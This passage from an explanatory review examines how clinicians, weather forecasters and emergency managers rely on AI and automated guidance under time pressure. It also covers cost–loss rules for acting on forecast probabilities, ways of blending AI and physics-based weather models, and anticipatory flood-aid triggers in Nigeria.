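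The experiments described so far all tested laypeople on unfamiliar tasks. Mastrianni and colleagues instead tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones. A recorded briefing of about 90 seconds described each child, and the clinicians then had 30 more seconds to finish choosing treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the findings as they came in. In others it also gave a recommendation on each of those two treatments at the end of the briefing. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

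The clinicians made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI and about 65% of the time with the summary and recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone produced no clear improvement, and neither display slowed the clinicians down.

The recommendations probably don't explain all of the difference in accuracy. The two displays were identical until the recommendation appeared, but of the answers that clinicians settled on during the briefing, 64% were right with the display that would later add a recommendation and 55% with the summary alone. Some of this gap arises because the 64% figure excludes wrong answers that clinicians changed after seeing the recommendation. Chance or the mix of cases may explain some of the rest.

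In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose an initial answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before any findings from the physical examination. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. This fits Klein's model, in which experts recognise a pattern from the first few signs and act on it.

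It also made the clinicians reluctant to change their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. When a correct recommendation contradicted a clinician's wrong answer, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 51 cases and corrected it in 15. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer, the clinician kept the correct answer in 29 cases and abandoned it in 2.

Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they had ignored the AI's recommendations altogether. Others worried that colleagues or lawyers might hold it against them if they overruled the AI in a real emergency. A junior surgeon said that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously", so the least experienced clinicians may resist the AI less than the group did on average. All the clinicians worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more receptive with more time.

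### Forecasters supervising automated storm probabilities

The closest tests with forecasters took place at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed between 2014 and 2017. In three-week trials each spring, a total of 30 Weather Service forecasters handled live and replayed storms with software that outlined each storm, tracked it and estimated how likely it was to produce a hazard. Emergency managers joined the trials from 2015 and made simulated decisions based on the forecasts. Some of the probabilities came from ProbSevere, a statistical model that combines radar, satellite and weather-model data and updates about every two minutes.

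James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, describe four levels of automation in the 2016 trial. Forecasters could draw a storm's outline and set its probability without automated guidance. They could start from the automated version and change any part of it, or leave the outline and motion to the software and change other features, such as the probability. They could also only watch as the software generated the forecast. If an automated outline misrepresented the threat, they could take it over or block it.

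Forecasters mostly treated the automated output as a first guess that helped them decide which storms to examine. Their use of it grew each year, which Karstens and colleagues link to improvements in the software, the guidance and the forecasters' techniques. Each trial had only six to nine forecasters, nearly all of them new each year, so some of the growth could reflect who took part. The growth also doesn't show that the forecasters were right to rely on the output.

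In an earlier study, Karstens and colleagues found that the automated probabilities were more reliable than the forecasters' own and covered a smaller false-alarm area, but did worse on other verification measures. Because each had strengths the other lacked, the results support combining them. Probabilistic forecasts were also more skilful than conventional warnings in a direct comparison, though it covered only two hail events, according to NSSL (2015), the NOAA laboratory that helped run the trials.

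James and colleagues asked the nine forecasters in the 2016 trial to rate their mental workload after each session on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46.6, with 71 points between the highest and lowest ratings. Automated guidance helped forecasters keep track of many storms, but using it was also one of the main contributors to their workload, along with the number of storms, the number of displays and the unfamiliar task of choosing probabilities.

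In recordings of the replayed cases, forecasters spent an average of 163 seconds on each update to a severe thunderstorm forecast, 189 seconds on lightning and 303 seconds on tornadoes, which had no automated outlines. Tornado forecasts also cover smaller areas and need more precision, so the lack of automation may not explain the whole difference. At these speeds, ProbSevere could produce a new probability before a forecaster had finished revising the last one. The forecasters responsible for lightning handled an average of 14.5 storms per case. If all had been active at once, updating each storm once would have taken about 46 minutes.

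A forecaster in that position can't check everything, so the software's default setting determines what happens to the storms she doesn't reach. If the software keeps updating them automatically, she ends up accepting its probabilities. If nothing goes out until she approves it, the guidance for those storms has no effect. Designers therefore partly determine whether a busy forecaster will over-rely or under-rely on a tool, whatever she thinks of it.

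*Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025) reports that forecasters have also used such probabilities in operations, outside the testbed, to follow storm trends and to improve their awareness and confidence.

### What a second look costs

The simplest way to discourage people from accepting advice unchecked is to make them commit to a judgement before they see it. In Swaroop's second experiment, over-reliance under time pressure was 44% among people who did this and 59% among those who saw the advice first. The people who committed first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and their average score was 0.76 compared with 0.74, a difference that could be chance.

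An extra 14 seconds matters little for one storm 15 minutes away, but over 20 storms it adds up to almost five minutes. If the extra time grows in proportion to the task, a forecaster who normally spends 163 seconds on an update would need nearly another minute for each, or more than 18 minutes for all 20. Judging before seeing the advice doesn't always take longer, however. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared judging before and after seeing the advice when identifying abnormalities on X-rays, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the time taken did not differ.

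A more serious drawback of judging first is that people may then pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which people were less likely to accept delayed advice, whether or not it was accurate. Judging first could make experts who already ignore most corrections ignore even more of them.

The other common remedy is an enforced pause. Rastogi's workers could not move on until their time was up, and the extra 15 seconds helped them reject errors. Whether a pause improves decisions overall depends on how good the advice is. For a yes-or-no decision:

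share of correct decisions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

In Rastogi's first experiment, giving users more time cut the share of planted errors they followed from 52% to 33%. Suppose the extra time also made them a little too critical, so that they followed 90% of right advice instead of 95%. With a tool that is right 60% of the time, the extra time would raise the share of correct decisions from 76% to 81%. With one that is right 90% of the time, it would lower that share from 90% to 88%. The gains and losses cancel out when the tool is right about 79% of the time. If a missed tornado is much worse than a false alarm, a pause before dismissing a storm may be worthwhile even with a more accurate tool.

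It therefore makes sense to pause only when the tool is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with 479 people, giving some of them 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The extra time alone did not help. When the AI was wrong and unsure, people who saw its answer were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people working without AI. Adding a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high raised the figure to 43.8%, closing only about a quarter of the gap. Overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

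The selective pause, which gave people more time only on the AI's weakest cases without telling them why, also made them agree with the AI less often on its strongest cases, perhaps because they came to underestimate it. The method also works only if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Forecasters could avoid that dependence by agreeing before the season which situations require a second look, just as they can agree in advance what probability should trigger a warning.

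Swaroop and colleagues found that some people consistently over-rely on machine advice more than others, and that people's behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the over-reliant half were 70% accurate when they made their own judgement before seeing the advice, and 55% accurate when they saw the advice first. The other half did about as well with the advice first and finished sooner. An office could replay past storms to find out which of its forecasters would benefit from judging first, and let the others see the advice straight away.

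### From online volunteers to the warning desk

People in a hurry stay close to whatever answer they had first, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to forecasters. It appeared among Rastogi's workers, laypeople whose first answer came from the AI, and the clinicians' reluctance to revise their own early answers is consistent with it. A forecaster's first answer depends on how her screens are laid out and the order in which she opens them. She may stay close to the tool's probabilities if the map already shows them when she sits down, but hold to her own reading if she begins with the radar.

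The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. Swaroop's puzzles displayed all the relevant information on screen and left no room for prior knowledge, whereas a forecaster may know that storms weaken when they cross a particular ridge. The volunteers also risked at most a few dollars in bonuses, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who take a real risk when they trust a tool. Experience doesn't guarantee better judgement. Hua and colleagues point out that some people who match faces for a living do no better than novices.

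Decisions with time limits of 2 to 60 seconds resemble work on tornado warnings more than hurricane forecasting, where the NHC has about three hours between the observation time and publication. A hurricane forecaster has time to compare models, but is more likely to run short when a model run arrives just before the deadline.

Karstens and colleagues designed the NOAA trials to be realistic and saw them as a source of hypotheses for more controlled studies. Researchers could run one such study with what the testbed already has. They would replay the same storms to two groups of forecasters with different time limits, alter the automated probability for a few storms, and count how often each group followed the altered values and how often it rejected the good ones.

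## When a forecast probability is high enough to act on

People who may have only minutes to act on a forecast can decide beforehand what probability would justify action. The simplest method, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, requires knowing only the cost of protecting against the hazard and the loss that protection would prevent.

### The cost–loss rule

Call the cost of protective action C and the loss it would prevent L. A user who acts pays C whatever the weather does. A user who doesn't act loses L only if the hazard arrives, so if its probability is p, the expected loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

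p × L > C, which means p > C/L

The cost–loss ratio, C/L, is the lowest probability worth acting on.

Suppose that closing a port costs $2 million and prevents $20 million of damage if a storm brings damaging wind. Closing is worthwhile on average when the probability of that wind is above 2/20, or 10%. If an AI tool gives a 15% chance, staying open has an expected loss of $3 million, so closing saves $1 million on average.

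This calculation takes the forecast "at face value", a phrase that *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses for comparing a probability with the cost–loss ratio without checking how reliable the probability is. Suppose the port's records show that when the tool forecast a 15% chance of damaging wind, it occurred only 8% of the time. The expected loss from staying open falls to $1.6 million, which is less than the cost of closing, so the port should stay open.

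The 8% is an estimate. If it comes from 8 cases in 100 forecasts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%, and records of extreme events usually contain far fewer than 100 forecasts. But mistakes close to the threshold cost little on average. On average, a manager who closes the port when the true chance is 8% wastes $0.4 million, while one who keeps it open when the chance is 50% loses an extra $8 million.

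The rule also implies many correct decisions will look like mistakes. If the 15% were reliable, closing would be right, yet 85% of such closures would prove unnecessary. For severe weather, *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced the DeepMind model, treats cost–loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical. Someone with a ratio of 0.01 should act on a reliable 2% chance of severe weather, even though it will not occur 98% of the time.

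### Why one warning can't suit every user

In the invented hail table, it hailed on 60% of the days with a warning and about 1% of the days without one. A user with a threshold of 10% should protect only on warning days. But a user with a threshold below 1% should protect every day, and one with a threshold above 60% should never protect. The warnings don't help these last two users, who would do the same thing without them. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold.

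*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared yes-or-no and probabilistic AI forecasts of unusual warmth one day ahead. Yes-or-no forecasts from an AI system called Aardvark had value only for users with cost–loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. Probabilistic forecasts from an AI ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. The gain at low ratios matters most for hazards, because most users facing severe weather have low ratios. The two sets of forecasts came from different AI systems, so the use of probabilities may not explain all of the gain.

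A model's average accuracy doesn't show which users it will help. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared forecasts for 2021 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen. The two had similar overall scores for temperature. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers deciding 15 days ahead whether to protect their plants from frost. The AI model cut costs by up to 15% for plants that die only in a hard frost, but raised them by up to 11% for plants that mild cold can kill.

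Some of this difference may arise because Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different record of past temperatures. They also had to invent the costs, because they found no weather decision that anyone had written out as a cost function. They suggest that real figures may be commercially or politically sensitive. A port has its own figures, so it can use past storms to calculate what acting on each model's forecasts would have cost.

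### When to wait for the next forecast

The port manager doesn't have to make a final decision when the probability is 8%. Suppose the next model run has a 20% chance of raising it to 30% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 2.5%. The weighted average of these two figures is 8%, as it must be if today's figure is right, because an expected fall would mean today's figure was already too high.

Suppose also that the port can still prevent the whole loss by closing after the next forecast run, but that closing in a hurry costs $3 million.

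| Next probability | Chance of this | Expected loss if open | Cost of late closure | Cheaper choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | $6 million | $3 million | Close |
| 2.5% | 0.8 | $0.5 million | $3 million | Stay open |

The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × $3 million + 0.8 × $0.5 million = $1.0 million

Closing the port now would cost $2 million. Staying open would cost an average of $1.6 million if the port could not close later and $1 million if it could, so the option to close late is worth $0.6 million. Waiting for the next run would gain nothing if late closure were impossible, because the port would have to stay open whatever the run predicted. Waiting would also gain nothing if a late closure cost $6 million or more.

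Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability is already above the threshold. Suppose the tool's 15% is reliable and the next run will give either 30% or 2.5%. The chance of 30% would then be about 45%, and waiting would cost about $1.6 million on average, compared with $2 million for closing at once. The simple rule therefore applies fully only at the last moment when action is still possible. For an island with one bridge, that moment comes long before the storm arrives, because people can't evacuate once the wind closes the bridge.

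In *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) tested a decision method of this kind on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions than three simpler methods in most of the settings they tried. To use it, people need to know the chance that the next forecast will give each probability, which an ordinary forecast doesn't include. In a later talk with the same title, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022) recommended that forecast providers consider publishing how much their forecasts have tended to change.

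That information would be especially useful for AI models whose output jumps between runs, as DeepMind's did for Hurricane Lowell. If a model's probability of damaging wind often jumps to 30% and then drops back, such wind will follow fewer than 30% of those forecasts. The manager would then have to correct both today's probability and the next forecast's before deciding whether to wait for it.

### Combining AI guidance with a second source

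A manager can also look for a second forecast now. Suppose 4% of storms passing near the port bring damaging wind. For today's storm, the AI tool and a physics-based ensemble both give a corrected probability of 8%.

The right way to combine the two depends on how they are related, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show for a range of formulas. If the evidence behind the two probabilities is independent, the manager should multiply their odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Both figures already include the 4% base rate, so the manager has to divide by its odds once to avoid counting it twice:

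combined odds = (0.08/0.92) × (0.08/0.92) ÷ (0.04/0.96) ≈ 0.18

Odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of about 15%, so the port should close. Each source roughly doubles the odds of damaging wind, so together they roughly quadruple them. Without the correction for the base rate, the combined probability would be less than 1%, which makes no sense when both sources indicate a storm more dangerous than average.

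If the two sources rely on exactly the same evidence, the second adds no information, so the probability stays at 8% and the port should stay open. The decision therefore depends on how independent the sources are. Independence here means that among storms that bring damaging wind, a low probability from one source doesn't make a low one from the other more likely, and among storms that don't, a high probability from one doesn't make a high one from the other more likely.

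Different AI models' errors are far from independent. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, including AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and compared their errors in predicting large-scale pressure patterns. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.51 for one-day forecasts and 0.60 for seven-day forecasts.

If two equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by 25%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Averaging ten such models cuts it by 45%, slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

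Shared training data, chiefly ERA5, is only one possible cause of the correlation between the models' errors. Garg and colleagues also started all ten models from the same ERA5 analyses, and some weather is hard for any model to predict. They didn't include physics-based models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the shared error is specific to AI.

*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and physics-based ensembles. The researchers blended temperature forecasts for sites around the UK from three ensembles: the Met Office's physics-based ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles. ECMWF's two ensembles are related because the AI model was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made with its physics-based model.

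A blend's error score equals the weighted average of its members' scores minus a term for how much their forecasts differ. Two days ahead, this term lowered the score by about 12% when the Met Office ensemble was paired with ECMWF's AI ensemble, about 11% when it was paired with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and about 9% when ECMWF's two ensembles were paired with each other. Two physics-based ensembles from different centres therefore complemented each other better than an AI ensemble and a physics-based one from the same centre. A manager looking for a second opinion has reason to consider which centre a model comes from as well as whether it uses AI.

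The differences are small, though, and the blends that included the Met Office ensemble did better mostly because that ensemble was more accurate at UK sites. The best blend used all three ensembles, so a related source is still worth including, with less weight. The main test covered one winter of ordinary temperatures, so it may not show how the models' errors are related in a violent storm.

Averaging probabilities can also understate the risk. Two forecasts of 8% average to 8%, even when independent evidence should raise the figure to 15%. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues got better temperature forecasts by correcting each model against past observations, blending the results and then correcting the blend. If the port has enough past cases, it could do something similar by checking how often damaging wind arrived when both sources gave about 8%.

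Decision-makers can also draw on local knowledge. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) distinguishes farmers who combine a new forecast with what they already know from farmers who take it at face value. The first group benefits whenever the forecast contains new information, but the second benefits only if the forecast is better than the information it replaces. An AI tool could therefore make an experienced harbour master's decisions worse if she stopped using her own knowledge of how a southerly wind affects the port.

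### What the rule leaves out

The port example assumes that closing prevents the whole loss. If half the damage would happen anyway, closing prevents only $10 million and the threshold doubles to 20%. The preventable loss is often uncertain. If it could be between $10 million and $40 million, the threshold could be between 5% and 20%. The manager could still close with confidence at a forecast probability of 30%, but at 8% a better estimate of the damage might be more useful than a better forecast.

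The rule also minimises average cost over many decisions, but a company that would go bankrupt from a single $20 million loss has good reason to close at probabilities below 10%, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

The person who decides may not bear all of the cost or the loss. Suppose the port's owner pays the full $2 million for closing, but insurers and ship owners would bear $15 million of the $20 million damage. The owner's ratio of cost to loss is then 2/5, so at a 30% chance of damaging wind the owner would save money by staying open, even though closing would be much cheaper for everyone combined. The total cost of an evacuation also doesn't show that hourly workers may lose a week's wages while salaried staff lose nothing.

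The rule is hardest to apply when lives are at stake. An emergency manager who uses it to decide on an evacuation has to put a value on both the lives the evacuation might save and the lives of hospital patients who might die from being moved. People who disagree about those values will disagree about the threshold, however good the forecast is.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how scientists at the International Whaling Commission saw no prospect of agreement on how to weigh the killing of a whale against the benefit to Inuit communities, so they recommended a hunting limit that left at most a 5% risk of the whale population shrinking. The recommendation eventually won broad support. An emergency manager could likewise order an evacuation whenever the chance of deep flooding exceeds an agreed threshold. The threshold still implies a judgement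 about what lives are worth, but people can accept it without agreeing on what that value is.

### How people use probabilities

Forecasters have long worried that people would misunderstand probabilities, or trust a forecast less if it included uncertainty. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested these concerns by asking people to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze.

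People who saw a probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, but those who also saw a probability were less affected. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with a probability gave the best results. This suggests that a tool should show the port manager both the 8% and the recommendation to stay open.

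The wording of a probability also affects decisions. Raftery describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when told the chance of wind above 20 knots, and far more when told the chance of wind below it, although either figure can be calculated from the other. Forecasters can also build the user's threshold into the display. A port with a threshold of 10% could ask for the wind speed with a 10% chance of being exceeded, and close if that speed is high enough to do damage.

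In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied trust over repeated use. They gave 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps, an AI tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Showing a range of earnings raised drivers' trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible. One version also used more cautious wording, "on average" instead of "you will earn", which made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much.

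The cautious wording did not make the estimates more accurate, so a display can increase reliance without making that reliance better justified. Neither study tested professional users on real hazards, and Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, notes that it is unclear whether everyone benefits equally from probabilities. Still, the two studies give forecasters little reason to hide uncertainty to protect trust.

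### What false alarms cost

A low threshold produces many false alarms, which may make people less willing to act on later warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a similar road-salting task and varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve people's decisions or their willingness to follow the advice, but adding a probability improved both. A forecast office that raises its threshold to avoid a few false alarms may therefore miss more storms without making people much more likely to follow its advice.

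Where false alarms do lasting harm, the rule can include it. If each unnecessary closure costs the port an extra amount F in lost goodwill, closing is worthwhile when

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

With F at $0.5 million, the port's threshold rises from 10% to about 12%. Even a fairly serious loss of goodwill justifies only a small change in the threshold, because L is so much larger than F.

Kox, Gerhold and Ulbrich (2015) surveyed German emergency services and found no single probability at which organisations begin to prepare. This follows from the cost–loss rule, since a fire brigade that only has to call in extra staff has a much lower cost–loss ratio than one that has to move its vehicles out of a valley. These differences make it hard for a weather service to choose one warning threshold for all of them.

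### Triggers agreed in advance

Humanitarian agencies increasingly set the threshold before the season begins. Under an approach called anticipatory action, they agree on a trigger, what they will do when a forecast reaches it, and where the money will come from, according to *Guidance* (2025) from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid.

In July 2025, humanitarian agencies and the government of Nigeria approved such a plan for floods along the Benue River in Adamawa State. The plan's thresholds use data from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and from Google Flood Hub, which uses AI to forecast river floods, according to *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (Anticipation Hub, 2025). On 8 September, two humanitarian funds released $7 million under the plan.

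The World Food Programme attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast that the river's flow at Wuroboki would reach at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days, so it is unclear how much the AI forecasts contributed. The trigger also wasn't fully automatic, because Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast before the programme spent the money, according to Anticipation Hub (2025).

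Within 72 hours, WFP had sent cash to more than 83,500 people. Aid of all kinds eventually reached about 350,000, and warning messages reached more than 400,000. Speed is the plan's clearest benefit, because the agencies didn't have to raise money or argue about the threshold while the river rose.

How much harm the programme prevented is less clear. In a story published by OCHA (2026), an adviser to Nigeria's vice-president recalled seeing families who still had their homes and farmers who still had their seeds. Her office had convened the review of the programme, so she is not a neutral source. A better test would compare these families with similar ones who received help only after the flood. The programme also covered only four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region, according to WFP.

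Organisers can estimate how many false alarms a river-flow threshold will produce by applying it to past forecasts and counting how often no flood followed. They can then use the cost–loss rule to work out how many false alarms are acceptable. The $7 million came to about $20 for each person who received aid. If that $20 prevented $60 of losses in a flood, the probability threshold would be one-third, and the programme would break even if no flood followed two of every three payouts. It could accept even more false alarms because some of the aid, such as vaccinating and deworming more than 288,000 animals, is useful without a flood.

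Agencies can avoid most false alarms by waiting until the water has risen. In neighbouring Niger, they released aid on 11 August 2025 after the river at Niamey reached 584 centimetres, above the trigger of 580 (WFP, 2025). A river gauge is much less likely to be wrong than a five-day forecast, but waiting for its reading leaves less time to act, and people are often short of time. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes Nigerian families who know that a flood is coming but can't do what they need to in time.

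A fixed trigger works as intended only if the model behind it stays the same. If developers update an AI flood model so that it no longer predicts too little water, its forecasts will reach the trigger probability more often, and a programme that uses the trigger will pay out for smaller floods than its designers intended. Agencies therefore need to retest the trigger on past floods after every major update. Operators whose equipment shuts down automatically at a set probability need to do the same, because nobody is there to notice that the same forecast probability now corresponds to a different level of risk.

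## How emergency managers decide what to believe

The World Food Programme spent its flood money in Nigeria only after the country's own weather and water agencies confirmed the forecast. Emergency managers often depend on forecasters in the same way. A county official usually hears about a storm from a forecaster who has already compared the AI guidance with other models, so she has to judge the forecaster, or the forecast office, as well as the model.

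Few emergency managers have time to examine a model. Greenberg and Anderson (2026) report in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Many emergency managers are probably what Bostrom and colleagues call "surface skimmers", people who could benefit from an AI model but have little AI expertise and no deep interest in how it works.

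### Judging the forecaster as well as the forecast

People who can't check a prediction can still judge whoever gives it to them. Bostrom and colleagues describe research in which three perceptions predicted how trustworthy people found someone who manages risks: whether that person can tell danger from safety, how readily they act when the danger is unclear, and how open and honest they are. An emergency manager can learn all of this about a local forecaster over a few storm seasons. If she knows he tends to warn early when in doubt, she can allow for it. An AI tool can also be better or worse at telling danger from safety, and it may have a built-in threshold for raising an alert, but she may never meet the person who set that threshold.

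*Social and Behavioral Influences on Weather-Driven Decisions*, a report to NOAA by Galluppi, Montz and colleagues, draws on surveys, interviews and observation to describe what emergency managers look for in a forecast. Six items came up every time: the hazard; its timing, location, duration and history; and the forecaster's confidence. Managers were comfortable with uncertainty, but wanted to know what the forecaster thought would happen. When they received only a range of possible outcomes, they often prepared too much or too little. If a message was incomplete, they looked for clues in its tone, its wording and what the forecaster had left out.

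Tone is a poor way to convey doubts about AI guidance, because a manager who hears only a forecaster's hesitation can't tell the reason for it. He may be hesitant because the storm is hard to predict, or because he has never seen a new model handle a storm like this one. The next model run may not settle the first doubt, but a colleague who knows the model might settle the second. It would help the manager more if the forecaster gave the chance of a flood and then said separately how much he trusted the model behind that figure.

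For *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecast Communication by Understanding NWS Partners' Decision Timelines* (2022), Morss, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 13 emergency managers and seven television meteorologists in Georgia, South Carolina and Texas in early 2020. They concluded that human forecasters add to the value of the National Weather Service's products and that the service should support this role. They also found a need for better information about likely storm surge more than 48 hours ahead. A more accurate AI forecast of a storm's track would help with that only if forecasters could turn it into a surge forecast for a particular stretch of coast. The interviews took place before AI models were in common use, so they can't show whether managers would value a forecaster as much if a model had a better record.

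### From the meteorologist to the fire crew

In *Emergency Management Decision Making during Severe Weather*, Baumgart, Bass and colleagues describe how an emergency manager uses weather information, assesses the weather and makes decisions. In a large emergency, several people share that work. According to Long (2024) in *Peering Beyond the Storm*, researchers have mostly used models of individual psychology to explain these decisions. Such models can easily overlook what happens when one person briefs another.

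Bostrom and colleagues give an example from wildfires. An incident meteorologist, who works with the team fighting the fire, interprets the output of an AI fire-weather model. A fire behaviour analyst watches conditions on the ground, discusses the output with the meteorologist, and predicts how the fire will behave and whether the wind will shift. The analyst tells a supervisor, and the message then goes to the crews. The meteorologist's experience affects how much he relies on the model, which in turn affects how much the analyst trusts it. The crews, who are most at risk if the model is wrong, are at the far end of this chain from the meteorologist, who knows the model's weaknesses.

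Bostrom and colleagues don't trace what happens to uncertainty along this chain, but it can disappear. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the wind will turn before 4 pm and drive the fire towards a crew's only road out.

| Person | What they know | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist | The model gives 30%, but it often misses wind shifts in steep valleys like this one | "About 30%, maybe more" |
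| Analyst | A shift is possible but unlikely | A map of the fire's most likely spread, with a note about the wind |
| Supervisor | The map shows the road staying clear | "Work the east side until six" |
| Crew | Where to work and for how long | |

The meteorologist's reason for doubting the model was lost in the first conversation, the 30% in the second, and the note about the wind in the third, although nobody said anything false. The analyst needed one map for the afternoon, and the supervisor had other crews to place. If each person passes on a caveat four times in five, it gets through three handovers only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

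People may deliberately leave a forecaster's doubts out of a briefing. An analyst who has seen the model do well all week may decide that the meteorologist is being overcautious and omit his reservation. Repetition can then make the forecast seem more certain than it is. A supervisor who hears the same wind forecast from the analyst, the dispatch centre and a phone app may think that three sources agree when all three have used one model.

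Galluppi and colleagues saw similar problems outside firefighting. In their small messaging experiment with safety managers at schools, shopping malls and sports arenas around Tulsa, Oklahoma, people kept reinterpreting weather information as they passed it along. Most emergency managers filter what they receive before sending it on, and their ability to interpret it varies widely. Often a colleague with an interest in weather but no formal training does the filtering.

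Some filtering is necessary, since a crew cutting a firebreak can't do much with a 30% probability. The supervisor could instead tell the crew to leave by the south road at once if the wind swings to the north-west. A crew is more likely to remember that than a percentage, and can check the wind for itself. Like the triggers aid agencies set before a flood season, the instruction works only if the sign appears early enough for people to act.

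### Using forecasts they only partly trust

Emergency managers in the southeastern United States have long dealt with forecasts that fail, because storms there often form quickly and over complicated terrain. The conference talk *When Uncertainty Is Certain* (Cross, LaDue and colleagues, 2019) reported on interviews with 43 emergency managers and first responders in 14 counties. Damaging storms had often reached them with late notice or none. They sometimes responded to a forecast or warning differently than they normally would, and the researchers called their attitude "amiable distrust".

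In the full paper, also called *When Uncertainty is Certain* (2021), Cross and LaDue described interviews with 35 emergency management staff and used the term "nuanced trust" instead. The staff had adapted to surprise storms, forecast storms that never came, gaps in the information they received and forecasters who saw events differently. They had changed their procedures so they could respond quickly if the forecast changed. This could reasonably be called trust or distrust, since they kept using the forecasts but prepared for them to be wrong.

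The interviews explain why managers hedge, but they can't show whether hedging led to better decisions than the standard procedure would have. Managers may also keep hedging after it has stopped being useful. A manager who keeps staff on standby because storms have often surprised her may continue after a better model has made surprises rare. She would then be relying too little on the new guidance because of the old guidance's record.

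Managers also have local knowledge that forecasters lack. For *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers*, Hoss and Fischbeck (2016) interviewed 17 emergency managers in towns along rivers. These managers used river forecasts to work out what the water would do locally, suggested precautions, and drew on their contacts and reputation to get people to act. A manager who does this puts her own reputation at risk, because residents may be slower to listen to her next time if the forecast is wrong.

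Hoss and Fischbeck have suggested that most emergency managers cope well with uncertain forecasts. Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, in *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* (2019), tested this by giving 231 county emergency managers hypothetical decisions about floods. Some chose between a plan certain to save 25 of 100 threatened homes and a plan with a 25% chance of saving all 100 and a 75% chance of saving none. Of this group, 65% chose the certain plan. Others saw the same choice described in terms of homes destroyed, with either 75 certain to be lost or a 75% chance of losing all 100. Only 9% of them chose the certain plan, a difference due to the wording alone.

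A second experiment is less convincing. Wernstedt and colleagues told some managers that a flood could damage "1 out of every 10 homes" in a community of 1,000, and others that there was a "0.1 probability" that homes could be damaged. On a seven-point scale, 68% of the first group leaned towards activating a costly emergency plan, compared with 39% of the second. They treat the two descriptions as equivalent and attribute the gap mainly to difficulty with numbers. But a manager could reasonably read the first as a flood that damages 100 homes and the second as a one-in-ten chance of a flood that damages many more. The managers may have been responding to different risks, which is a reason for forecasters to state what a probability refers to.

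Only 17% of the invited managers took part. The South had 14% of the respondents but has 45% of US counties, so the survey provides little evidence about managers like those Cross and LaDue interviewed.

### Chatbots, paperwork and hazard models

There is much less evidence about how emergency managers treat AI guidance, and most of it concerns other kinds of AI. Greenberg and Anderson report on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 people from 37 governments, nonprofits and research organisations. The AI tools participants mentioned most often were large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which they used to take notes, translate, summarise information and draft plans and training exercises. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration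 from several days to hours.

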